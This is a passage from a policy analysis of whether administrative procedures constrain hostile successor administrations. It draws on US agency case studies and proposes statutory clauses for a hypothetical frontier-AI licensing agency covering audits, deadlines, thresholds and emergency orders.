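| Federal Trade Commission | The click-to-cancel rule | Decades with almost no new rules | No general duty to make rules |
| Toxic Substances Control Act | Most of the 1989 asbestos ban | Late evaluations and long queues | The default, and too few staff |
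| State frontier AI laws | Little record so far | An attorney general who ignores violations | A single main enforcer |
| Bills in Congress | None is law | None is law | The default differs from bill to bill |
| Federal review of models and chips | Almost nothing | A rule dropped by press release and two models withdrawn at ninety minutes' notice | The exemption for export controls |

In the four older cases, procedure repeatedly stopped or delayed agencies that wanted to act. It seldom forced reluctant agencies to act, except where the chemicals law set deadlines that outsiders could sue to enforce.

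Procedural constraints seem to hold best under six conditions: repealing the statute requires the consent of several veto players; someone has the standing, money and motive to sue; courts will review the decision; the agency cannot reach the same result another way; inaction leaves the coalition's preferred policy in place; and the agency keeps its staff and funds. Seven cases are too few to show which conditions matter most, and recent events have strained all six.

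### Repealing the statute

No hostile successor in the seven cases got its way by repealing the law that set the procedure. The statutes lasted, as Lewis's survival figures for agencies might suggest, but policy under them changed substantially. A coalition needs its statute to survive, but cannot assume that the policy will survive with it.

Congress can also avoid the Senate's usual requirement that 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate, because budget bills and resolutions under the Congressional Review Act need only a simple majority. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026), in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, count one use of the act before 2017, 16 in 2017 and three in 2021. In 2025 Congress used it to cancel decisions that were years old or that the Government Accountability Office had considered ineligible, including the EPA's approval of California's vehicle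 standards. Cancellation under the act is more drastic than an ordinary repeal because the agency may not reissue substantially the same rule without a new statute.

In September 2026 a federal judge ruled against the EPA's attempt to make the California approvals subject to cancellation. Law360's *Judge Decries 'Gamesmanship' In Nixing EPA Waiver Moves* describes the ruling as an initial blow to the strategy. Republicans will lose both shortcuts in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress.

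### Someone who can sue

Insurers went to court and saved the seat-belt rule because they would have paid for the injuries. In April 2025, the Department of Energy repealed a federal limit on the water flow of showerheads with several nozzles, and nobody sued. It acted a week after President Trump ordered the repeal, with no comment period and no explanation beyond the order. Hart-Curran and Kranz suggest that nobody sued because almost every showerhead already met the limit. An agency can skip required steps with little risk if nobody loses enough to go to court.

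A challenger's lack of standing can also protect a rule, as it protected the 2024 asbestos ban. In frontier AI cases, businesses such as the legal software company Legion would probably find it easier to establish standing, because they could point to an immediate loss.

### Courts that rule in time

Even a plaintiff with a good case may win nothing if the court rules too late. In July 2025 the EPA postponed pollution deadlines for steel mills until April 2027 through an interim final rule, citing good cause for skipping public comment. Environmental groups sued the same month. The agency took comments afterwards and issued a permanent version in December. In July 2026 the D.C. Circuit (2026) held that, even if the EPA had lacked good cause, the court could provide "no meaningful relief" because the later rule had replaced the interim one. The court also upheld the extension, according to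 ELR's *Clean Air Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026).

The agency therefore got five months of delay before it finished taking comments, without penalty. Its permanent rule might have survived anyway, so the missing step may not have changed the outcome. But the decision gives agencies a reason to act first and consult later, especially when they mainly want a few months' delay.

*Loper Bright* gave judges more control over what statutes mean by ending *Chevron*, the 1984 doctrine of deference to agencies. A new administration must now persuade a court that its reading of a law is the best one. The decision left earlier rulings under *Chevron* in place and lets judges give weight to readings that an agency adopted early and kept. A coalition therefore gains if its first appointees interpret the statute soon after it passes and their successors keep that interpretation.

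The end of *Chevron* deference is less helpful to the enacting coalition if judges read the law more narrowly than the coalition intended. Under *Chevron*, a later administration could sometimes restore a broader reading. Now the court's reading binds later administrations whether they support the law or oppose it, which is why the legal argument in the greenhouse gas case matters so much.

### Other routes to the same result

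On 9 April 2025 President Trump directed agencies to repeal unlawful regulations without notice and comment where the good cause exception allowed it. The White House's *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations* lists ten Supreme Court decisions that agencies should check their rules against, beginning with *Loper Bright*. It argues that keeping an unlawful rule is contrary to the public interest, and that comment is unnecessary when a Supreme Court ruling requires repeal.

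Nachmany, in *“Good Cause” to Deregulate*, defends the directive as a quick way to bring agencies back within the limits Congress set. The argument has some merit, since officials who sincerely believe a rule is illegal may not want to spend a year taking comments on it. But the directive lets an agency decide that its own rule is illegal. Even if the agency is right, it can often choose what to do next, such as repealing only part of the rule. In 1982 the D.C. Circuit held that an agency needed notice and comment even to repeal a rule that it had adopted through a defective procedure.

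Few agencies have used the directive's theory, according to Hart-Curran and Kranz, and no court appears to have ruled on it directly. Judges have rejected similar arguments. In December 2025 a federal court in Massachusetts overturned a halt to federal approvals for wind energy, holding that an instruction from the president did not sufficiently explain the halt. The D.C. Circuit was more lenient in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* (2026). It let an agency change its position with little explanation because it agreed with the agency's new reading of the law, which left the agency no discretion.

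Agencies often skip public comment under both parties. The Union of Concerned Scientists, whose count Hart-Curran and Kranz cite, found that agencies skipped it for about 31 per cent of final rules between 20 January and 31 July 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* reports GAO's figures for 2003 to 2010, when agencies issued about 35 per cent of major rules and 44 per cent of others without a proposal. The two counts may not be fully comparable, but they don't suggest that the practice became more frequent in 2025. Agencies do seem to be using it for different purposes, such as postponing costly pollution controls.

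A president can also use powers that earlier presidents left unused. The Clean Air Act lets the president exempt plants from toxic emission standards for two years if the technology to meet them is unavailable and national security requires the exemption. Trump was the first to use this power. In October 2025 the EPA withdrew its own delay of the standards for coke ovens, which make fuel for steel mills, because it no longer thought companies faced significant immediate difficulties in complying. A month later Trump exempted every coke oven facility anyway. The government argues that courts have little power to review such decisions.

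Agencies have had less success asking judges to cancel a predecessor's rule. The Eighth Circuit turned down the Securities and Exchange Commission in September 2025. The D.C. Circuit refused to cancel parts of a drinking water rule in January 2026 and the soot standard in June. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) uses the soot standard as an example of the burden of accumulated procedure, since the EPA spent three years and processed 700,000 comments to change one number. But the standard has so far survived a change of administration, so some of that work may have been worthwhile.

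### Why inaction is harder to stop

In McNollgast's formula, procedure makes it harder for an agency to issue a rule, and the burden grows as the rule moves away from the original bargain. An agency that issues no rule avoids this burden entirely, however far it has drifted from the bargain. American courts reinforce this difference between making a rule and not making one.

In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs that it had not approved for that purpose. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review such refusals. The Court thought agencies better placed than judges to decide whether a violation occurred, whether the agency could win and whether the case is worth the staff time. It also reasoned that an agency that refuses to act is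 not usually using its power to restrict anyone's liberty or property.

Statutory guidelines can overcome the presumption that courts may not review an agency's decision not to enforce. The Supreme Court did not decide what judges should do about a general policy of non-enforcement so extreme that the agency has abdicated its duties, and plaintiffs have seldom won on that ground. Plaintiffs may also lack standing, as the Court held in 2023 when Texas and Louisiana challenged federal guidelines on which immigrants to arrest.

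*Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) limits when courts can order an agency to act. A statute required the Bureau of Land Management to protect certain areas so that Congress could later preserve them as wilderness, and environmental groups argued that the bureau was letting off-road vehicles damage them. The Court ruled unanimously that judges can compel only a discrete action that the law requires. They cannot enforce a broad duty to manage land well, because they would end up supervising the agency's daily work. Under this test, a court could probably order the Licensing Agency to decide an overdue application, but not to "keep its tests up to date".

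Deadlines meet the *Norton* test, so outsiders could get a court order over the EPA's late chemical evaluations. But a judge who enforces a deadline cannot normally dictate what the agency decides, and courts do not always order an agency to act when it misses one. In 1991 the D.C. Circuit accepted that the Food and Drug Administration had missed a 180-day limit for generic drug applications, but refused to intervene because an order would only have moved one company ahead of others in the queue.

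Outsiders have somewhat more leverage when they formally ask an agency to make a rule, because the agency must explain a refusal. They can win in court, as they did in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, but that case took years and the ruling required the EPA only to make a new decision on the request.

Legal protection for agency inaction helps whoever prefers the result when the agency does nothing, and that is not always the side that opposes regulation. A Licensing Agency hostile to new models could leave applications undecided, and developers would then be the ones asking a court to order a decision.

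### The consumer bureau

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) after the 2008 financial crisis and funded it through the Federal Reserve so that hostile legislators could not cut its funding through annual budgets. But the bureau's head decides how much to request, and in February 2025 the acting director, Russell Vought, requested nothing for the next quarter. That summer Congress passed a budget bill that cut the maximum the bureau can request by almost half.

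Vought announced plans to cut the staff by 90 per cent, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Court declines to consider request to cut CFPB workforce* (2026). The employees' union sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge blocked mass dismissals. She found that the administration probably lacked authority to effectively eliminate an agency to which Congress had given specific functions. The full appeals court left the injunction in place in June 2026 but returned the case to her for reconsideration, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Sends CFPB Restructuring Dispute Back To District Court* (2026). The administration wanted to keep 556 employees. Berry's *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed* (2026) reports that in July the judge approved an agreement between the bureau and the union to suspend the layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director. A Senate committee approved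 the nominee, Brian Johnson, in September and sent his nomination to the full chamber.

The injunction kept the bureau in existence but protected much less of its work. Staff numbers had already fallen from 1,723 to 1,174 when the administration submitted its smaller plan. In May 2026 the bureau said it would move everyone to Washington, which was likely to drive resignations, according to Cai's *Federal court blocks Trump from enacting new plans* (2026). In the year to June 2026 the bureau started one public enforcement action, ended 16 existing orders and closed about 40 per cent of its pending investigations, according to National Law Review's *CFPB's Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift* (2026).

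The bureau presents this as a choice to concentrate on identifiable victims and clear legal authority. A new administration is entitled to some choice of priorities, and *Heckler* makes that choice hard to challenge. Still, a later director could rebuild more easily with 1,174 staff than with fewer than 200, roughly the number the first plan would have left.

Other enforcers have taken over some of the lost work. Ballard Spahr's *The CFPB Has Retreated* (2026) describes private lawyers organising to bring cases that the bureau has dropped, partly through a training programme run by the District of Columbia Bar. They can do so only where legislators had already given private parties the right to sue.

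### Removing commissioners

Presidents could already dismiss the consumer bureau's single director at will, so the bureau's recent history may suggest what other agencies can expect after *Trump v. Slaughter*. Members of at least eight independent agencies had sued over their removal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*.

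The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument that Congress needs to protect commissioners from the president so that they can act as neutral experts. It said such protection often produces only "increased subservience to congressional direction". An enacting coalition in Congress might want that subservience, but the Court treated it as a defect. The Court left open whether the Federal Reserve is different. On the same day, it ruled that Trump had failed to let Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook argue her case when he dismissed her for cause (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). Such a hearing helps only officials whom the president needs a reason to dismiss.

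*Slaughter* did not change the procedures that commissions must follow, but it may make breaches harder to notice. Commissioners from the minority party used to publish dissents, which warned Congress and gave challengers arguments. The three-to-two vote on the click-to-cancel rule helped persuade judges that another round of comments might have mattered. A president who dismisses the minority members also removes their dissents and opposing votes.

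Career staff may lose protection too. Moe had expected winning coalitions to rely on professional staff to resist political interference, but Caputo notes that a February 2026 rule created a category of career officials whom the government can dismiss at will. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, told the ABA Journal that the opinion could give the president direct control over nearly all federal employees.

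### Weak procedure or slow courts

Hart-Curran and Kranz's examples can support the view that procedural constraints were weak after January 2025. The administration delayed pollution controls, exempted whole industries and repealed a showerhead rule by order, and each change took effect before a court could rule on it. The repeal of the greenhouse gas standards followed the full procedure and still took effect. The consumer bureau nearly stopped bringing new cases, though its procedures had not changed.

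Court decisions in 2026 support the view that procedural constraints can hold. A judge blocked a rule limiting foreign students' visas the day before it was due to take effect. Higher Ed Dive's *4-year visa cap for international students halted by federal judge* reports that the government had allowed only 32 days for comment and had not meaningfully addressed the concerns in some 22,000 comments. The judge struck down the rule in November (Republic World's *US Judge Strikes Down Trump Administration Rule Restricting Stays for Foreign Students* (2026)). Another judge struck down a $100,000 fee for skilled-worker visas, partly because there had been no public comment, although a different court had upheld it (The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026)). In November a third judge paused a ban on new insurance brokers in the federal health marketplace (Foretek's *Judge Pauses Ban On New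 ACA Insurance Brokers* (2026)).

Courts have applied the same requirements to the previous administration. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) ruled against a Biden-era regulation on cooking appliances because the Department of Energy had issued it without advance notice or comment.

These rulings are not a representative sample, and higher courts may reverse some of them. They do suggest that procedure still works fairly well against a new rule that hurts people with lawyers, especially if a judge will suspend the rule before it takes effect. Procedure works less well against postponements, exemptions and non-enforcement. The view that procedure proved weak therefore fits the consumer bureau much better than the visa rules.

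An agency may also reuse earlier work. *DOL Prevails Over AFL-CIO's Union Disclosure Rule Challenge* (Brill, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a judge let the Department of Labor finish a six-year-old proposal on union finances without a new comment period. The proposal would date from Trump's first term. If other courts agree, a coalition that runs out of time could leave a proposal unfinished and complete it after the next election it wins.

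### Differences between the subjects

Some of the differences between the cases come from what the agencies regulate. Asbestos and soot do not change, so a twenty-year-old rule on them can still work, but a rule on AI testing that old would probably be useless even if no successor had changed it. In *Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism*, Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2025) argue that rules for digital products are sometimes already outdated when they appear, and difficult to revisit. How long a rule lasts is therefore a better measure of success for chemicals than for AI.

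Mistakes are also easier to reverse in some fields than in others. Anthropic could restore its models soon after Commerce withdrew its order, although customers had lost time and work. Nobody can take back the pollution that steel mills release while a court considers a delay, or a dangerous model once others have copied its published weights. A slow court therefore does more lasting harm when the regulator has been too lax about such a model than when it has wrongly kept one off the market.

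The number of companies also affects whether procedural constraints hold. The Federal Trade Commission could hardly negotiate with every business that sells subscriptions. Only a few companies build frontier models, so officials can deal with them privately and may not need a rule at all.

National security gives officials more discretion, but how much depends on the statute. In the student visa case, the government invoked national security, and the judge said its argument "borders on the absurd". He could examine the claim because the Administrative Procedure Act applied. The export exemption rules out that kind of review for an order like the one Anthropic received.

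## Designing binding procedures for a frontier AI regulator

The right clauses for a frontier AI law depend on what kind of future agency head the coalition fears. Some members may expect one who approves every model, and others one who blocks models without good reason. Many of the clauses that restrain one kind help the other.

| | Coalition fears a lax successor | Coalition fears an overreaching successor |
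|---|---|---|
| Duties and powers | Agency must test every covered model | Agency may act only on listed grounds |
| Burden of proof | Developer must show that the model is safe | Agency must show that it is dangerous |
| Missed deadline | Model stays off the market | Developer may release it |
| Hearings | Before the agency weakens a test | Before it blocks a model or adds a duty |
| Enforcement | States and outsiders can sue | Developers get fast court review |
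| Duration | Duties are permanent | Powers expire unless Congress renews them |

The APA makes repealing a rule about as hard as writing one, but a statute for one agency can treat the two differently. It could require a hearing before the Licensing Agency removes a safety test and only a short comment period before it adds one. A coalition that fears both weak and excessive regulation could instead require hearings for large changes in either direction and let the agency make small ones quickly. This resembles the moderate insulation Stephenson favours.

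### Burden of proof and deadlines

Requiring companies to prove that drugs are safe tends to delay them, while requiring an agency to prove that chemicals are harmful tends to leave dangerous ones on sale. A statute for frontier AI could assign the burden of proof according to how much officials already know. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes an "epistemic" definition, which covers only models whose risks regulators do not yet understand, so models leave the category as officials become familiar with them. Following the same principle, a statute could require a developer to prove the safety of any model that clearly outperforms every model the agency has already evaluated, and require the agency to prove the danger of any other. This would spare most models a long review, but a successor agency could shift the burden by choosing the tests used to decide which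 models count as new.

Deadlines need similar care, including limits on when the agency can pause them. A sample clause might give the agency 60 days to decide and allow one pause of 20 days if the developer has left out required information. (The time limits and amounts in all the sample clauses here are invented.) Without limits on pauses, an overzealous agency could keep asking for more tests, and a slow one could press developers to agree to "voluntary" delays, as companies do when their new chemicals are under review. Even with these limits, an agency short of time may refuse a safe model or approve a dangerous one to meet the deadline.

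Time limits may also help the statute survive in court. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect developers to argue that release restrictions violate the First Amendment's protection of speech. They think courts would probably uphold a licensing system anyway, partly because of its procedural safeguards.

### Confidential evidence, staff findings and audits

Notice and comment works badly when the main evidence is a developer's unpublished test results. Publishing them could reveal trade secrets or help attackers, but outsiders can't challenge results they haven't seen. For a similar problem with AI tools that agencies buy from private suppliers, Caputo proposes a protective order, which lets a court and the challengers' experts examine confidential material without making it public. The Licensing Agency's statute could extend this to rulemaking. The agency would publish its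 proposal with a summary of the evidence, show the full results to approved outside experts, and base its rule only on evidence those experts had been able to examine.

Vetting the experts would take time, and each extra reader could leak secret material. A hostile agency might approve only friendly experts or label everything secret, so a judge should settle disputes about access. Caputo also warns that AI-generated comments are already flooding rulemakings and suggests checking that each commenter is a real person.

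A second clause could stop the agency head from ignoring the technical staff without explanation. Before each licensing decision, the staff would file a signed finding, and an agency head who disagreed would have to publish her reasons, with any classified details going to congressional committees. Under *State Farm*, a court may strike down a decision that contradicts the agency's own evidence, so challengers could cite a critical finding in court. The clause also gives the staff more power, which increases the risk of bureaucratic drift, and may make them write with lawsuits in mind. An agency head could get around it by replacing the staff or telling them to make no finding. The statute could discourage her from blocking findings by delaying any licence until one is on file, but there is no good way to stop her from replacing the staff now that the government can dismiss many career officials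 at will.

Outside auditors are harder for an agency head to replace if neither she nor the developer controls them. Illinois lets each developer hire its own auditor, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. If the agency chose them, a future agency head could pick lenient or hostile ones. A lottery among qualified firms avoids both problems. Developers could pay for audits through a common fund at fixed rates. The agency could dismiss an auditor only for listed reasons, such as a conflict of interest, and only after a hearing. Each report would go to the agency, Congress and the state attorneys general on the same day, so no single official could suppress it.

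Few people outside AI companies know enough to audit them. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests requiring reviewers to sell their shares in AI companies and limiting the proportion of staff who come from the industry. The easiest way around an audit duty is to narrow the audit's scope. A successor who could not choose the auditors might still tell them to check only whether a developer had published the right documents, so the statute should list what auditors must examine.

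### Lawsuits, funding and emergency orders

A right to sue works best when it is tied to a specific duty. The Toxic Substances Control Act lets anyone petition the EPA for certain rules and sue if the agency refuses or does not answer within 90 days. The Licensing Agency's statute could do the same for petitions to test a particular model. It could also list the circumstances in which the agency must investigate, since such guidelines can overcome the presumption that courts may not review an agency's decision not to enforce. Plaintiffs would still need to show an injury. A duty to publish information may help, because the Supreme Court held in 1998 that voters had standing when they could not get information that a statute required to be public. Courts have since been stricter about what harm the missing information must cause.

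Lawsuits would let outsiders decide part of what the agency works on. A lax agency could respond by quickly rejecting every petition with a page of standard reasons. An overzealous one could invite its allies to sue and then agree to settlement terms that it could not easily have adopted through rulemaking. Public comment on settlements would make this harder.

Funding an agency outside the annual budget protects it from a hostile Congress, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was still vulnerable to an acting director who requested no money. A better clause would set developers' fees by formula, make them due automatically and reserve a fixed share for testing. This would weaken Congress's control over the agency, so a coalition that fears overreach should demand a cap. A hostile successor could still leave the money unspent and posts unfilled. If some of the fees went directly into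 the auditors' fund, at least the audits could continue.

Emergency orders should expire quickly. A sample clause might let the agency suspend a model immediately for 14 days if it gives the developer written reasons, and renew the order once after a hearing. The agency would then have to start an ordinary proceeding or let the order lapse, and it could not issue another on the same facts. A coalition worried that the agency will be too lax would also require it to decide within 72 hours whenever its technical staff recommend a suspension. The drawback of the time limit is that some dangers last longer than 28 days. An overzealous successor might also get around the clause by using export controls, which the Commerce Department has used against Anthropic, so the statute should rule out other emergency powers over models, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act does.

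### Changing the definition of frontier AI

All of these clauses depend on what the statute covers. A threshold fixed in the statute, such as the states' 10^26 operations, becomes outdated. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed this threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Other capable models fall below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think this is almost certainly true of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

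Legislators can let an agency update the definition of which models a law covers. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set an initial threshold of 10^26 operations and required a state agency to set the threshold from 2027. If the agency failed to act, the old threshold would have stayed in force, so the law would still have had a definition, though possibly an outdated one. *Legal Considerations* notes that the bill also excluded models that cost less than $100 million to train, and that only legislators could have changed this figure. As computing became cheaper, powerful models might have fallen below it and outside the law.

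The Licensing Agency should be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its number, because changing the number alone may not be enough. American export controls in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. The Clinton administration repeatedly raised the limit to keep up with ordinary computers, until the measure became obsolete and the controls were ineffective for several years. Since *Loper Bright*, Congress needs to expressly grant the power to change the measure, but a grant that is too broad could run into the major questions doctrine. A list of permitted measures, such as computation, test results and spending, would reduce both risks.

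The European Union divides this power differently. Article 51 of its AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers can rebut the presumption by showing that their model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does this by *delegated act*, a measure in which the Commission uses power given by the legislature to amend or supplement details of a law.

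Chapter XI of the European Union's AI Act sets out the procedure for delegated acts. The Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the delegated act, and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. The delegated act takes effect only if neither objects within three months, a period that either can extend by another three.

Under the EU procedure, a new threshold takes effect if legislators do nothing, whereas under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill the old one would remain. The EU procedure protects fairly well against an overzealous Commission, since either the Parliament or the Council can block a change. It protects less well against a lax one, because the Commission decides when a change is necessary and the Parliament and Council cannot use the procedure to make one themselves. They would need a new law, although that need not take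 long. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act less than two years after it entered into force.

| Who sets the threshold | Lax successor | Overzealous successor |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature, in the statute | Cannot raise it, but need not ask for an update | Cannot lower it |
| Agency, by rule | Can raise it or let it become outdated | Can lower it if courts accept the reasons |
| European Commission, by delegated act | Can decline to update it | Parliament or Council can block a change |

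Congress could not copy the EU procedure exactly, because the Supreme Court held in 1983 that Congress cannot overturn an agency's decision without sending its own decision to the president for signature or veto. Congress could require a three-month wait before a new threshold takes effect, but a president who supported the threshold could veto a resolution to block it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of the problem by regulating companies instead of models. Their sample statute covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They expect this figure to need fewer updates, because companies change more slowly than models do. But the statute would not cover a small company with a dangerous model, and large companies might try to divide their spending among affiliates to stay below the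 threshold.

Ordinary rulemaking is slow compared with AI progress. According to Mark and Scher, White House review can take 90 days before a rule is proposed and another 90 before it is final. Public comment in between takes 30 to 60 days, or up to 180 for complex rules. With 60 days for comment and another 60 before a major rule takes effect, the total is 300 days, not counting the time to draft the rule or answer comments. Approval to collect new information from companies can take more than 200 days, though some of that could overlap with the other steps. Ball estimated in 2025 that the cost of a given AI capability falls about tenfold in a year. At that rate, it would fall by about 85 per cent in 300 days.

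Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the regulator from all three requirements. That would let a careful agency keep up, but it would also let a hostile one abandon a test overnight, and the export-control exemption shows how officials may use that freedom. A narrower exemption seems better. The statute could let the agency halve or double the threshold once a year, after 14 days of comment and without White House review, and require full rulemaking for larger changes. A determined successor could still double the threshold every year, so the statute should also limit the total change.

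### When officials learn what passes

Clear standards and full records make it easier to catch an agency breaking the law. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, argues that they can also help a later government abuse its power legally. His model concerns AI that governments use in their own administration, such as to process benefit claims. Because these systems give uncertain answers, officials surround them with fixed thresholds, standard reasons and review rules. A successor inherits these and can revise a doubtful decision repeatedly until it passes.

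In the model, the chance that such a successor finds a damaging action that passes review is

p = 1 - exp(-(m + n × x × s))

Here m is the exposure without standardised AI review, n is how sensitive the system is to repeated attempts, x is the share of decisions that go through AI review, and s is how far officials have codified that review. With invented values of 0.05 for m and 0.5 for both n and x, increasing s from 0.4 to 0.9 raises p from about 0.14 to 0.24.

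Codification also makes open abuse less likely to succeed. In Peterson's model, democratic controls fail if either open abuse or formally valid abuse succeeds, so whether more codification helps overall depends on how much open abuse it still prevents. The table uses the same invented values and adds invented figures for open abuse.

| Chance that open abuse succeeds | Total risk at s = 0.4 | Total risk at s = 0.9 |
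|---|---|---|
| Falls from 0.30 to 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Falls from 0.10 to 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.30 |

Peterson expects the first rules and records to prevent much open abuse and later ones to prevent less, so codification may help at first and do harm later. This result comes from a theoretical model that he has not fitted to data. He also acknowledges that codification could reduce the risk if it removed enough legal ambiguity.

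The formula would apply directly to the Licensing Agency only if the agency used AI to review its own decisions. It does not measure the risk from developers who learn to pass safety tests, or from an agency head who stops enforcing the law. But the mechanism could work without AI, because an agency head whose lawyers have a detailed checklist of what courts accept can keep rewriting a weak decision until it meets every item.

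In Peterson's model, *auditability*, which helps overseers see what officials did, reduces risk, while *standardisation*, which helps insiders predict what will pass, increases it. The Licensing Agency should therefore keep complete records, including rejected drafts, but it need not let officials try out decisions on the reviewers. The statute could limit how often officials resubmit a decision, keep reviewers separate from the officials who carry it out, and provide a quick way to reverse abuses. If such safeguards halved n in the example, p would be about 0.15 even with s at 0.9. They would also slow honest officials who want to correct a mistake.

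### Private regulators, audit-based review and broad discretion

Ball doubts that a single government regulator can keep up with AI, and proposes private ones. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. Developers could choose to join one and submit to yearly audits. In return, a developer could not be sued for harm that users cause by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. To discourage developers from choosing the most lenient body, the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, and every developer that body had certified would lose its protection.

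This would limit an overreaching successor well, because participation is voluntary and the commission would have no general power to make rules. A lax commission is a bigger problem, as with the FRONTIER Act's verifiers. Here, companies certified by weak bodies would also keep their protection from lawsuits. Even a willing commission might hesitate to punish a body that had certified most of the industry.

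Others want a mandatory body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American securities brokers under federal supervision. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, lists Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among those who favour the idea. Morgan thinks FINRA violates the Constitution because it enforces federal law through people who were not appointed as federal officers. His organisation, the Washington Legal Foundation, has made that argument in a pending case.

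The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more sympathetic but expects such a body to become steadily more governmental. In the 1930s the Securities and Exchange Commission mostly left stock exchanges to regulate themselves, and its chairman compared federal power to a shotgun "behind the door". Congress gave the commission much more control in 1975, and an appeals court has since found that FINRA probably cannot expel a firm before the commission reviews the case. Cato instead proposes a group of specialised private evaluators, each supervised by an existing agency, with government officials making any decision to punish a company or block a model. This division seems sensible for the Licensing Agency too, because private experts can update tests quickly, but a successor agency should not be able to avoid responsibility for a refusal by attributing it to them.

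Caputo would keep the agency public and change what courts examine. His proposal, "deference to audit", applies to AI tools that agencies use to make decisions. An agency would document how it had tested and monitored each tool and obtain independent verification. Judges would then presume that the technical parts of the agency's decision were reasonable, although challengers could still point to specific faults. If an update significantly changed a tool's decisions, the agency would have to give notice and explain the likely effect.

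Courts could review the Licensing Agency in a similar way by asking whether it obtained a proper audit before approving or refusing a model. One audit could support many decisions. But deferring to audited decisions protects whoever controls the auditors. Caputo relies partly on audit units inside agencies, which a hostile agency head could fill with allies, and partly on outside bodies such as the Government Accountability Office. A coalition worried about successors should want courts to defer only when the audit comes from outside the agency.

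Legislatures also have reasons to write much less procedure. Nobody knows which tests will matter in three years, and a statute that requires many hearings may keep the wrong ones in place. In de Figueiredo's insulation game, a coalition that expects to win most elections gains little from hampering its own agency. Discretion would also let the agency react to a new danger within days. But a lax successor would inherit the same discretion, and a dangerous model might spread before the next election. Broad discretion is better suited to tests and technical standards than to decisions to release a model's weights, because officials can correct tests and standards later.

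### A worked package

A coalition that included both developers' allies and safety groups might agree on the following clauses.

1. **Coverage.** The law covers developers that spend over $1 billion a year on advanced AI, and any other model above a computation threshold. The agency can halve or double the threshold once a year after 14 days of comment, but needs full rulemaking to move it further than that from the original figure.
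2. **Release.** The agency has 60 days to decide on a licence, with one 20-day pause. The developer must prove the safety of a model that clearly outperforms those already evaluated, and the agency must prove the danger of any other. If the agency misses the deadline, the developer may release the model only if the audit found no serious fault.
3. **Audits.** A lottery assigns auditors from a public list, and a common fund pays them. The existing list stays in force until the agency replaces it by rule.
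4. **Overrides.** An agency head who approves a model against an audit or staff finding must publish her reasons, and the licence takes effect 14 days later.
5. **Tests.** Removing a test from the statute's initial list requires a hearing. Tests that the agency adds expire after five years unless it adopts them again.
6. **Courts.** State attorneys general can enforce developers' duties and challenge overrides. Developers can get a court ruling on a refusal within 30 days.
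7. **Money.** A formula sets developers' fees, up to a cap, and sends part of them directly to the audit fund.
8. **Emergencies.** The agency can suspend a model for 14 days and renew the order once after a hearing. It has no other emergency power over models, and nor does any other federal agency.

A lax successor neglects the work without trying to dismantle the law. She leaves posts empty and misses deadlines, but the audits continue, and their results determine which models developers can release when the agency's decision is overdue. State attorneys general can penalise companies that ignore their duties. The tests would slowly become outdated, however. A court could order her to carry out a review that the statute required, but it could not make her do it well. Developers might object in court that the second clause gives private auditors government power. The agency could reasonably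 reply that it can overrule an audit at any time by making its own decision.

A hostile successor who wants to make the law meaningless might approve every application, replace the technical staff with allies and try to remove the most demanding tests. The hearing requirement would slow the removals, and the lottery would prevent her from choosing auditors. If she approved a model that had failed its audit, a state would have 14 days to ask a judge to stop the release, but it would need to show an injury and persuade the judge quickly. If the state failed and the developer published the weights, a later ruling could not undo the release. Nothing in the package would stop her if Congress and the president repealed it.

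An overzealous successor might refuse most new models, keep asking for information and suspend any product that worried her. The limits on pauses and emergency orders would prevent her from delaying a model indefinitely without a decision. She would need full rulemaking to extend the law to small developers by cutting the threshold far below its original level. She would have the most freedom with the newest models, whose developers must prove safety. A court would uphold her refusals if the evidence was uncertain and her reasons were sound, so some safe models would stay off the market.

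Developers would have to accept up to 80 days of review for each new model, and safety groups would have to accept that familiar models reach the market unless the agency can prove them dangerous. If the developers' allies insisted that every overdue model go on sale whatever its audit found, a lax successor could approve any model by letting the review deadline pass, and safety groups would have little reason to agree.
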